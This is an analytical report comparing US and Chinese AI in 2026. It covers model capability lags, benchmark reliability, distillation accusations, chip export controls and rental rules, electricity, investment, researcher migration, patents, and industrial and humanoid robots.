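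The better reason to believe CAISI is that organisations with other interests get similar answers. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, has published estimates that overlap with CAISI's. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown China behind over the past year, while Americans have kept describing it as "catching up". She attributes that description partly to people confusing model quality with things like electricity supply and the number of engineers.

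Companies' own results deserve more suspicion. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with models that were eight months old. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber security test (Semafor, *New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, 2026). A company can choose which results to publish, so one win is weak evidence of how its model would do on other tests. American companies have the same incentives. According to Stanford HAI, critics accused Meta in 2025 of using special versions of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings, although Meta disputed this. Some public tests are also badly made. Stanford researchers estimated that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used mathematics test, were invalid.

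In distillation, a company sends many requests to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this with millions of exchanges. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

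The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect plenty of material on ordinary programming but very little on attacks. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to block requests to translate a program or solve a puzzle. Chinese models may be weaker on difficult, unfamiliar tasks.

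Even if the accusations are true, the measured abilities are real, because a model that learned to write a program by imitation can still write the program. But a company that depends on distillation needs someone else to build the better model first, so it can get close to the leader but will struggle to overtake it. It will also fall further behind if the leader gets better at detecting and blocking the copying. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, according to Tom's Hardware, but their effect on Chinese models is still uncertain.

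Another weakness is that nearly all these estimates measure from the date a company releases a model, since outsiders usually can't test unreleased ones. If an American company holds back a finished model for three months while a Chinese company releases its model immediately, the real gap between the two laboratories is three months larger than the public lag. If the Chinese company waits instead, the real gap is smaller than the public lag. Because we don't know how long each company waits, the public lag is a better guide to what people can use than to what exists inside the laboratories.

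The tests may also be slightly unfair to Chinese models. UK AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, as an expert user might, and says it has probably underestimated them a little. Most tests also give each model the same amount of text to work with, although Chinese models are much cheaper. At advertised prices, UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Claude attempt would cover about 70 with the Chinese model. The extra attempts help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

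### Where the gap is widest

Chinese models seem to fall further behind American ones on long tasks than on short ones. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, although the two had performed equally well on short hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best American model at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI gives these results less weight than those from its short tasks, because it has fewer long simulations. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. Losing track of long plans would matter well beyond cyber security, because companies want agents that can work for hours without help.

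The lag can also grow suddenly when the best models jump in ability. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest increases in hacking ability it had ever seen, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched American models from before that jump, so we can't infer from its lag of four to seven months how long China will take to match the models that came after the jump.

A reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability for 2026 is four to eight months, and six or seven is more likely than four or eight. Nine months is possible by the end of the year, but there is little evidence for it. The gap is close to zero in competition mathematics and small in everyday conversation. It is widest in turning software flaws into working attacks, in long tasks that a model must complete alone, and in programming and reasoning problems that developers could not prepare for.

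## Who has the chips, the electricity and the money?

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China and attracts far more private investment, but China is adding electricity supply about ten times as fast. China is mainly short of chips, because the US government has limited sales of the best ones since 2022 and Chinese factories have made up only part of the shortfall.

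Developers need compute to run experiments, train models and answer users' requests (inference). Training a model is a one-off job, but inference continues for as long as people use the model. Stanford HAI notes that the energy used for inference can exceed the energy used for training within months. A company that is short of chips therefore has to choose between training its next model sooner and serving more customers now.

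### How much computing power each country has

Chips vary widely in speed, so researchers count them in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to Stanford HAI, the world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the total had grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022.

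Other counts are close to Epoch AI's customs-based shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11%, measured by the electrical power of the chips. Epoch AI's older *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gave China 15% and the United States about three-quarters in May 2025, but it covered only large clusters of chips. According to the website *US vs China*, those data include just 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, so the lower figures are probably more reliable.

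Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the AI compute in China. This implies that China had about two million in total, or 12% of the world's stock, which roughly matches the other estimates.

Chinese companies can use more than China's 10–12% share of the chips because they also rent chips in other countries. In the United States, the leading laboratories may not control most of the American total. Five large American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and they use much of it for other purposes or rent it to other customers.

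Counting data centres is even less useful. China has 449, fewer than Germany or the United Kingdom, but far more AI compute than either.

### Who makes the chips

Most AI chips pass through several companies. Nvidia designs its chips but pays TSMC to make them. Huawei is China's leading designer, and its main manufacturer is SMIC, which is also Chinese. Foreign export controls keep SMIC from getting the most advanced chip-making machines.

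According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips accounted for 4.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 11.4 million a year later. That increase of about 6.7 million is more than three times China's entire stock.

Huawei's output is harder to establish, but the estimates above put a rough ceiling on it. If China has two million H100-equivalents and 660,000 of them were smuggled, the other 1.3 million or so were either bought legally or made in China. Even if Huawei had made all of those, its output over several years would equal only a fifth of what Nvidia added in 2025.

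Chip quality is harder to compare than volume. H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip can calculate under ideal conditions, but chips often have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, but warns that this ranking may not reflect real-world performance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, defending American policy, said China's chips are "probably many years behind" but gave no measurements, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026). SAN describes Chinese chips as much weaker than American ones but good enough for most general tasks, and Chinese companies have adapted their most advanced models to run on them.

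Memory is another weakness for China. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to the processor and moves large amounts of data in and out quickly. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Even if a Chinese manufacturer learned to make better processors, it could still be short of memory for them.

### How the export controls changed

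The October 2022 export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China. American officials wanted to slow China's progress in AI and limit its military uses, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang said Nvidia could 'be of great service' to China*. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that complied with the limits, but later rules restricted several of those too.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department also banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The department did not say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

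President Trump's administration has both tightened and loosened limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US limits, and about three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese buyers, and the US government would take 25% of the revenue. Under a rule published in January 2026, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they should be refused.

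We know what happened next in unusual detail because the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records in November. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The figures cover the H200 and a similar chip from AMD, another American company. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* gives details for four buyers:

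| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| **All companies with Chinese ties** | **More than 3.4 million** | **879,868** |

An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the approved chips could have increased China's compute by more than 40%. Filling the full request would have nearly tripled it.

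All four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But only Tencent was on the list throughout the licensing period. The Pentagon added the other three in February, quickly withdrew them and listed them again in June, after the approvals. Tencent's share was 17%, which is still large given that the policy was meant to keep chips from China's armed forces.

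None of the approved chips had reached China by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Beijing was part of the reason. In August, Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 purchases, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Sales then grew, and in the three months to October Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s in China, only about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue.

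In November Washington turned its attention to the chip rental market. American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, on suspicion that some had gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent had pushed for tighter rules for months, while other advisers worried about upsetting relations with Xi. Bessent won the argument just before he and Trump left for Asia.

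The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so a Chinese company can still rent enough for small projects but not for training a frontier model. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

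The day after the summit, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed. Chinese companies may still buy H200s under licence, but nothing more advanced. However, Nvidia announced that week that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, even under licence.

Congress may tighten the limits. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, lists bills that would let Congress block chip licences, require location tracking in advanced chips, and press allies to stop servicing chip-making machines in China. The last could matter most in the long run because it would affect how many chips China can make.

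### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese companies behave as if they don't have enough good chips at home. They sought millions of H200s, although the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, and they rented computing power abroad. Buyers also paid for smuggled chips.

The requests for 3.4 million chips came before mid-May, and Beijing later restricted some purchases. China's low orders for the H200 in the autumn, which Bessent described as a "paucity", may therefore reflect Chinese government policy more than what Chinese companies want.

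It is harder to show how much the shortage slowed the models themselves. Stanford HAI finds that American models have used more training compute than Chinese ones, but American companies have stopped publishing their figures, so recent comparisons rely on estimates. The best Chinese models were only about four to eight months behind in 2026. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, but we can't observe that. Chinese companies also had less private money, which could have slowed them even if they could have bought any chip.

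The controls also seem to have helped Chinese chip makers find customers. SAN, citing the Brookings Institution, reports that Chinese companies supply more than 40% of China's AI chip market. Before 2023 their share was almost zero and Nvidia's was more than 90%. Epoch AI says Huawei moved ahead of Nvidia because official Nvidia exports paused after the United States tightened its controls on the H20.

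A company's market share can rise without its output rising. If Nvidia sells nothing in China for six months, Huawei's share there grows even if Huawei makes no extra chips. The Chinese government has also discouraged large companies from buying Nvidia chips, and it kept restricting some purchases after Washington relaxed its own limits. China would probably have tried to replace American chips even without US export controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to hurry.

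Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disagree about whether the United States should sell AI chips to China. Huang argues that sales will keep China dependent on American technology, while a ban will force Chinese rivals to improve. Amodei argues that the United States shouldn't sell the chips at all because sales would strengthen China's industry. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

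Huang is probably right that a protected home market helps Huawei. But his plan requires Beijing to let Chinese companies become dependent on Nvidia, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it won't. The weakness in Amodei's position is that a ban only works well if officials can enforce it, and Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China, though he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

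### Electricity

The world's AI data centres had a combined power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is equal to about 5% of the 540 gigawatts of generating capacity China added that year, and 55% of the 54 gigawatts the United States added.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates China's advantage, because much of China's new capacity is solar and wind power, which produces its full output only some of the time. Even so, electricity is unlikely to limit Chinese AI in the next few years, since China could power many more chips than it can get.

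The United States has the opposite problem. SAN describes an energy bottleneck and an ageing grid, and reports an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, or about 9% of the country's electricity. That is an average of about 49 gigawatts. Building enough power stations isn't sufficient, because a new data centre also needs a connection to the grid. If the connection comes late, expensive chips may sit unused while newer ones come onto the market. For this reason, large technology companies have started funding their own energy projects.

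Cheap and plentiful electricity can partly make up for less efficient chips, because a company can run more of them and accept a higher power bill. But it still has to get the chips, so China will benefit much more from its electricity if Huawei and SMIC can increase production.

### Money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford figures reported by MeriTalk (2026). The figure for China was $12.4 billion, which *US vs China* puts at about one twenty-third of the US figure.

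This ratio is a poor measure of total spending. It counts only the money that outside investors put into AI companies, so it excludes what Alibaba or Tencent spend on data centres from their own revenue. It also excludes most of the money from China's government guidance funds, which use public money to support industries the state wants to grow. These sources matter more in China, where start-ups have fewer private investors and, as SAN reports, often have to sell shares to the public earlier than American ones.

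Nobody outside the Chinese government has a complete account of this spending, but two other figures suggest that it is large. Huang put China's AI market in 2025 at $50 billion, four times the private investment figure. He was complaining that American companies couldn't sell there, so he had a reason to choose a high number. The chip estimates are better evidence. If Chinese organisations had spent only one twenty-third as much as American ones, we would expect a similar gap in computing power, but the United States has only about seven times as much as China. We can't convert that ratio directly into dollars, because prices differ between the two countries and chips are only part of the cost of AI, but it does suggest that the real spending gap is much smaller than 23 to one.

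The American figure also omits corporate spending, which is now larger than private investment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI (long-lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) at close to $1 trillion a year. Most of this spending is probably American, since the five largest American owners hold so much of the world's compute.

This spending has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total has grown, by taking over chips that other companies had been using for other purposes. Epoch AI expects this to continue through 2026 but warns that the two laboratories may control a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total supply of chips. To keep up their current pace, companies would have to raise total spending well above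 $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI thinks would require dramatic changes in the economy.

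## Where do the researchers and the research come from?

More of the world's leading AI researchers were educated in China than in any other country, but more of them work in the United States than anywhere else. China also publishes more AI papers and grants far more AI patents, while American organisations release more of the most important models.

### Where leading researchers study and work

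The American think tank MacroPolo built its Global AI Talent Tracker to find out where the best AI researchers come from and where they work. MacroPolo (2020) defined the best as researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, which many people in the industry consider the top AI research conference. It estimates that they are roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. MacroPolo treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, so a Malaysian who took a first degree in Beijing counts as Chinese.

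The first edition followed a random sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Nearly 30% had earned their first degree in China and about 20% in the United States, according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Chance could move either figure by three or four percentage points in a sample this size, so China's lead is too large to be due to chance. More than half of the 675 had moved abroad after their first degree, most often to the United States. Over half of those with a first degree from China moved to the United States for graduate school or a job.

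MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the 2023 update, again found that the United States was the top place for these researchers to work. People with first degrees from American or Chinese universities made up 75% of the top researchers at American institutions, up from 58% in 2019. The combined figure doesn't show which group grew more, but American laboratories clearly employ many people who studied in China. If the United States made it harder for Chinese graduates to stay, it could hurt American laboratories and help Chinese ones.

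The tracker has two important gaps. Both editions came out before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they don't show whether the people behind the latest Chinese models trained in China or abroad. The tracker also misses researchers who no longer publish, and many people who build frontier models work for companies that keep their methods secret.

### Are researchers still moving to the United States?

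Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These percentages have different starting points, so they don't mean that 80% of the fall happened in the last year.

The 89% is almost certainly a fall in net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, although the wording suggests that Stanford HAI counted only arrivals. Stanford HAI illustrates the finding with a chart of net flow and doesn't publish a separate count of arrivals. Suppose 1,000 researchers move to a country each year and 800 leave, for a net gain of 200. If departures rise to 978 while arrivals stay the same, the net gain drops to 22, a fall of 89%.

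The data come from Zeki, a company that has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. About 220,500 of them live in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, which is second. Stanford HAI reports that the American net gain of researchers peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. These numbers are 12-month averages and appear to mean people per month. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 researchers in 2022 and 312 in 2025, and the 2025 gain was about 0.14% of the researchers already there.

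If the two percentages describe the same data, they imply a net gain of about 236 people a month in 2017 and 130 in 2024. Net migration had therefore already fallen by about 45% before it collapsed, which a comparison between 2017 and 2025 doesn't show.

Recent changes to American immigration policy can't explain when the fall began. *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025), by the consulting firm BCG, notes that the flow of technology workers into the United States began to decline more than two years before those changes. It attributes the decline mostly to weaker hiring by American technology companies and less movement of skilled workers worldwide. The peak in Zeki's data fits BCG's timing. However, BCG published its analysis in July 2025, so it can't show how much policy contributed to the steep fall over that whole year.

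Researchers don't seem to have chosen another country instead. The United Kingdom had the second-largest net gain in 2025, of only about 62 people. India's once very large net loss shrank to about 203. This suggests that more Indian researchers stayed at home or returned, perhaps because of weak hiring, stricter visa rules or better jobs in India.

The data have three weaknesses:

- **They leave out China.** Zeki covers 21 other countries, and their net flows for 2025 add up to almost exactly zero. This suggests that Zeki counts only moves among those 21 countries. If so, the 89% figure tells us nothing about how many researchers left American laboratories for Chinese ones.
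- **Recent moves may be missing.** Zeki assumes that people still live at their last known location until their public profiles show otherwise. Someone who moved to California in late 2025 may still count as living in Germany. But about four in five moves would have to be missing to explain the whole 80% fall, which seems unlikely.
- **Everyone counts equally.** If American laboratories recruited 50 of the world's best researchers while 100 less experienced developers left the country, the data would show a net loss of 50. The laboratories might still be stronger than before.

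The last weakness matters most for competition over frontier models, because the people who design them are a tiny part of a group of 658,000. The fall is better evidence that the United States has become less attractive to AI workers in general than that it is losing the most able ones.

### Papers and citations

The table shows Stanford HAI's main comparisons of research output.

| Measure | Period | United States | China |
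|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations of AI papers | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 59 | 35 |
| Share of AI patents granted | 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Share of citations of AI patents | 2010 to 2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |

Some articles put China's share of papers at 23.2% and its share of patents at 69.7%. Those figures probably come from the previous edition of Stanford's report and describe 2023.

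The apparent fall in China's share of papers, from 23.2% to 17.8% in a year, is probably due to missing data. Stanford HAI assigns a paper to a country by its authors' institutions, and in 2024 it had no country for 39.3% of papers. It thinks this figure is unusually high because the database it uses changed. Without those papers, China's share is about 29% and the American share about 12%. Both estimates assume that the unassigned papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest. The count also covers only papers in English, so it leaves out research published in Chinese.

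American papers have more influence on average. They received about one and a half times as many citations per paper as Chinese ones, based on each country's share of citations divided by its share of papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since researchers also cite papers to criticise them or because a topic is fashionable, but they do show which work other researchers noticed.

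The two countries are much closer among the most influential papers. American papers in the top 100 fell from 64 for 2021 to 46 for 2024, while Chinese papers rose from 33 to 41. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each, so the two counts may overlap. The 2024 list may also change, because its papers have had less time to collect citations.

Secrecy may explain part of the American decline. Companies working without academic partners produced 19 of the top 100 papers for 2022 but only six for 2024, while they produced 91% of notable models in 2025. If an American company keeps an important discovery to itself, the discovery strengthens the country's models without adding to its citations. The top 100 is therefore a better measure of open research, most of it at universities, than of what the leading laboratories know. Still, the list makes it hard to argue that China's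 best models are behind because the country lacks capable scientists, and the shortage of chips is a more likely explanation.

### Notable models

The count of notable models comes from Epoch AI, whose expert staff choose models that advance the state of the art, have historical importance or attract many citations. The Stanford HAI edition from April 2026 used Epoch AI's list from 12 February and gave the United States 50 notable models for 2025, China 30 and South Korea five. The revised edition uses the list from 22 April and gives 59, 35 and eight. The counts rose because Epoch AI had added more models from 2025 to its list.

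These additions make comparisons over time misleading. Stanford HAI finds that the number of notable models fell in every major region in 2025, but comparing the latest figures with earlier counts would suggest a surge in both the United States and China. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai gives those earlier counts as 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. The discrepancy presumably arises because Epoch AI has since added many models to its list for 2024 as well. China may well be catching up on this measure, but determining how fast would require comparing all the years using the same version of the list.

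The number of models is also a weak measure of their quality, because a company that releases one excellent model a year will rank below one that releases five good ones. OpenAI had 20 notable models in 2025, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven, but an Anthropic model led the Arena rankings in March 2026.

### Why China has so many patents

Patent offices around the world granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024, and China accounted for about 98,000 of them. China's share has risen from under 20% to 74.2% over the past decade, while the American share has fallen from its 2015 peak of 42.8%. China's larger population explains part of its lead over the United States. China had about six times as many AI patents in total, but about one and a half times as many per person, with about 7 per 100,000 people compared with 4.7 in the United States.

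Stanford HAI assigns each patent to the office that granted it first, whatever the inventor's nationality. If an American company received its first patent for an invention in China, the patent would count as Chinese. Most inventors probably file at home first, so this is unlikely to change the overall picture. Stanford HAI also counts an invention patented in several countries only once, so repeat filings abroad don't inflate China's total.

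A larger problem is that the number of patents depends on what a patent costs and what its owner gains from it. Suppose a company has made a small improvement to a program that recognises faces. A patent would cost $5,000 and bring in $3,000, so the company doesn't apply. If the city government offers $4,000 for every patent granted, the company will apply, because it would now gain $2,000. The country's patent count rises without any new invention. Tax breaks for firms that hold patents, or promotions for professors who obtain them, have the same effect. So does a patent office that accepts smaller improvements or lets inventors split one idea into several patents.

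Incentives can also lower the number of patents. A patent makes an invention public, so a company that finds a better way to train a model may keep it secret, particularly if copying would be hard to prove. The leading American laboratories already withhold their training code and the size of their datasets.

If rewards had encouraged many patents of little value, we would expect a large share to go uncited. About 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 19% of American ones. But South Korea's share is 42%, so the problem is not unique to China. Citation customs also differ between countries, and inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country.

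American patent filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American patents much less often. This is evidence against the idea that China's patents are mostly worthless. China's six-to-one lead in patents greatly overstates its lead in invention, if it has one, but many of those patents contain ideas that American inventors have had to take into account.

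## Which country leads in robots?

China installs far more factory robots than any other country and builds nearly all of the world's humanoid robots. Several richer countries have more robots per factory worker, and Japanese companies remain strong in precision parts. American companies are probably ahead in the software that controls a robot's movements, though the evidence is mostly expert opinion.

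### Factory robots

An industrial robot is usually a mechanical arm. The world's factories used 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. China had about 2 million at the end of 2024, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, which came second.

China's lead in new robots is even larger. Japan's installations fell by 19% in 2025, which moved the United States into second place, far behind China.

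| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | Fewer than 25,000 | 469 |

Chinese demand comes from several industries. Electronics companies bought 27% of the robots installed in China in 2025, and car makers and metal and machinery companies bought about 22% each, according to *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. American demand depends more on cars. The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026) reports that the car industry accounted for 13,500 of about 38,000 installations, or 36%, so a bad year for car makers would reduce robot sales by a larger share in the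 United States than in China.

Chinese robot makers supplied 55% of their home market in 2025, but foreign suppliers' installations in China grew faster, by 27% compared with 15% for Chinese brands. Foreign companies installed about 159,000 robots in China that year, four times the total installed in the United States. China's boom therefore also benefits Japanese and European robot makers. In April 2026, IFR still described Japan as the world's predominant robot manufacturing country.

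### Why China's robot density fell from 470 to 166

Robot density adjusts for the size of a country's workforce:

robot density = robots at work ÷ manufacturing employees × 10,000

South Korea has the highest robot density, at 1,066, followed by Singapore at 873, according to IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). China ranks 19th at 193, above the world average of 152 but well below the American figure. Chinese factories would need about five and a half times as many robots as they have to match South Korea.

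China used to rank much higher. IFR had put its density at 470 for 2023, third in the world and ahead of Germany, Japan and the United States. Michael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, found that this figure relied on too low a count of workers. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implies about 37 million manufacturing workers. But a Chinese government census that year counted 105 million, plus another 18 million who were self-employed. The lower number seems to come from a category in China's statistical yearbook that dates from the planned economy and leaves out private companies. With 105 million workers, the density for 2023 is 167.

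In April 2026 IFR switched to newer Chinese labour data and published a figure of 166 robots per 10,000 workers. This nearly matches Michael's estimate, but partly by luck, because his figure is for 2023 and IFR's is for 2024, when China had more robots. With two million robots, that density implies about 120 million workers, so IFR apparently includes the self-employed too.

The later rise from 166 to 193 is probably real growth, because both figures use the newer data. China's density grew 16% in a year, while American density grew 5%. If those rates continued, China would overtake the United States in about five years. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade group A3, also expects China to move up quickly (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*).

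Density figures for other countries can also change sharply. South Korea's fell from 1,220 to 1,066 between two editions, even though its factories installed 30,000 robots in the year between them. A revised count of workers or robots is a more likely cause than factories scrapping enough robots to explain the drop.

Robot density also depends on what a country makes. Car and electronics factories use a lot of robots and clothing factories use few, so South Korea, which makes many cars and electronics, would rank high even if its managers were no keener on automation than managers elsewhere. Density is a reasonable guide to how automated a country's factories are, but the total number of robots is more useful for judging which country's suppliers will get the most experience and the largest orders.

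### Counting humanoid robots

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with arms, a head and often legs, so that it can in principle work in places designed for people. Three research firms have estimated humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global's estimate is the lowest (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026), Counterpoint Research's (2026) is higher, and IDC's is the highest (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026).

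| | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint Research | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humanoids | About 19,100 | More than 22,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| AgiBot (China) | About 8,400 | About 9,700 | More than 8,600 |
| Unitree (China) | About 5,900 | More than 7,000 | About 5,000 |

The highest total is almost a third above the lowest, and the firms disagree even about the output of Unitree, one of the industry's best-known companies. Part of the difference may come from how they define a humanoid. Galbot, another Chinese company, sells a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, which one analyst might count as a humanoid and another might not.

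The counts agree that Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots. Their share of shipments was 97% according to Smart Analytics Global and 95% according to IDC. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives a lower share, also from IDC, but Koetsier explains that this figure is the share that Chinese customers bought. If that is right, at least 17% of the humanoids shipped went from Chinese makers to buyers abroad.

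American companies ship far fewer humanoid robots than Chinese companies. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to estimates in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026).

Humanoid robot shipments kept growing over the summer. Companies shipped more than 16,000 between July and September, bringing the total for the first nine months of the year to over 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

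### What humanoids do, and how well

TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the lowest of the three counts. Counterpoint Research's breakdown suggests that most humanoids are not used in factories. It puts 13% in manufacturing, 5% in warehouses and logistics, and about 19% in service and guiding, with more than 60% going to entertainment, research and the production of training data.

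Both could be right if "commercial" is defined broadly enough. A company that rents out a dancing robot for shop openings is using it commercially, but the robot isn't doing industrial work. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more helpful, and they imply that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. In 2025, factories installed an average of about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months.

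IDC's figures are closer to Counterpoint's. About 69% of humanoids went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. (The data centres are probably places where robots practise tasks and record the results, since IDC (2026) lists "data collection" among the main uses in 2025.) The share doing practical work is rising from a low level.

Much of the recent growth comes from parks and shops. The Chimelong theme parks in southern China expect to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of 2026. Counterpoint's analysts still describe factory and warehouse use as proof of concept, meaning that customers are testing whether the robots can do the job. The analysts expect clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

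Shipment figures don't measure how often the robots break down. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told Chan that humanoids are "fragile in operation" and depend on highly structured environments. This is an expert's judgement, not a measured failure rate, but it is consistent with how customers use the robots. One Beijing cleaning service sends a human cleaner along with its robot, which can fold clothes and sort shoes.

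Sporting events are a poor test of reliability. In August 2026 a robot called Tien Kung Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's world record, but a factory robot has to work eight-hour shifts day after day. Shops may be a better test, because round-the-clock work with constantly changing stock can expose faults that laboratory tests miss. Galbot's robots already sort medicine in nearly 100 pharmacies, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

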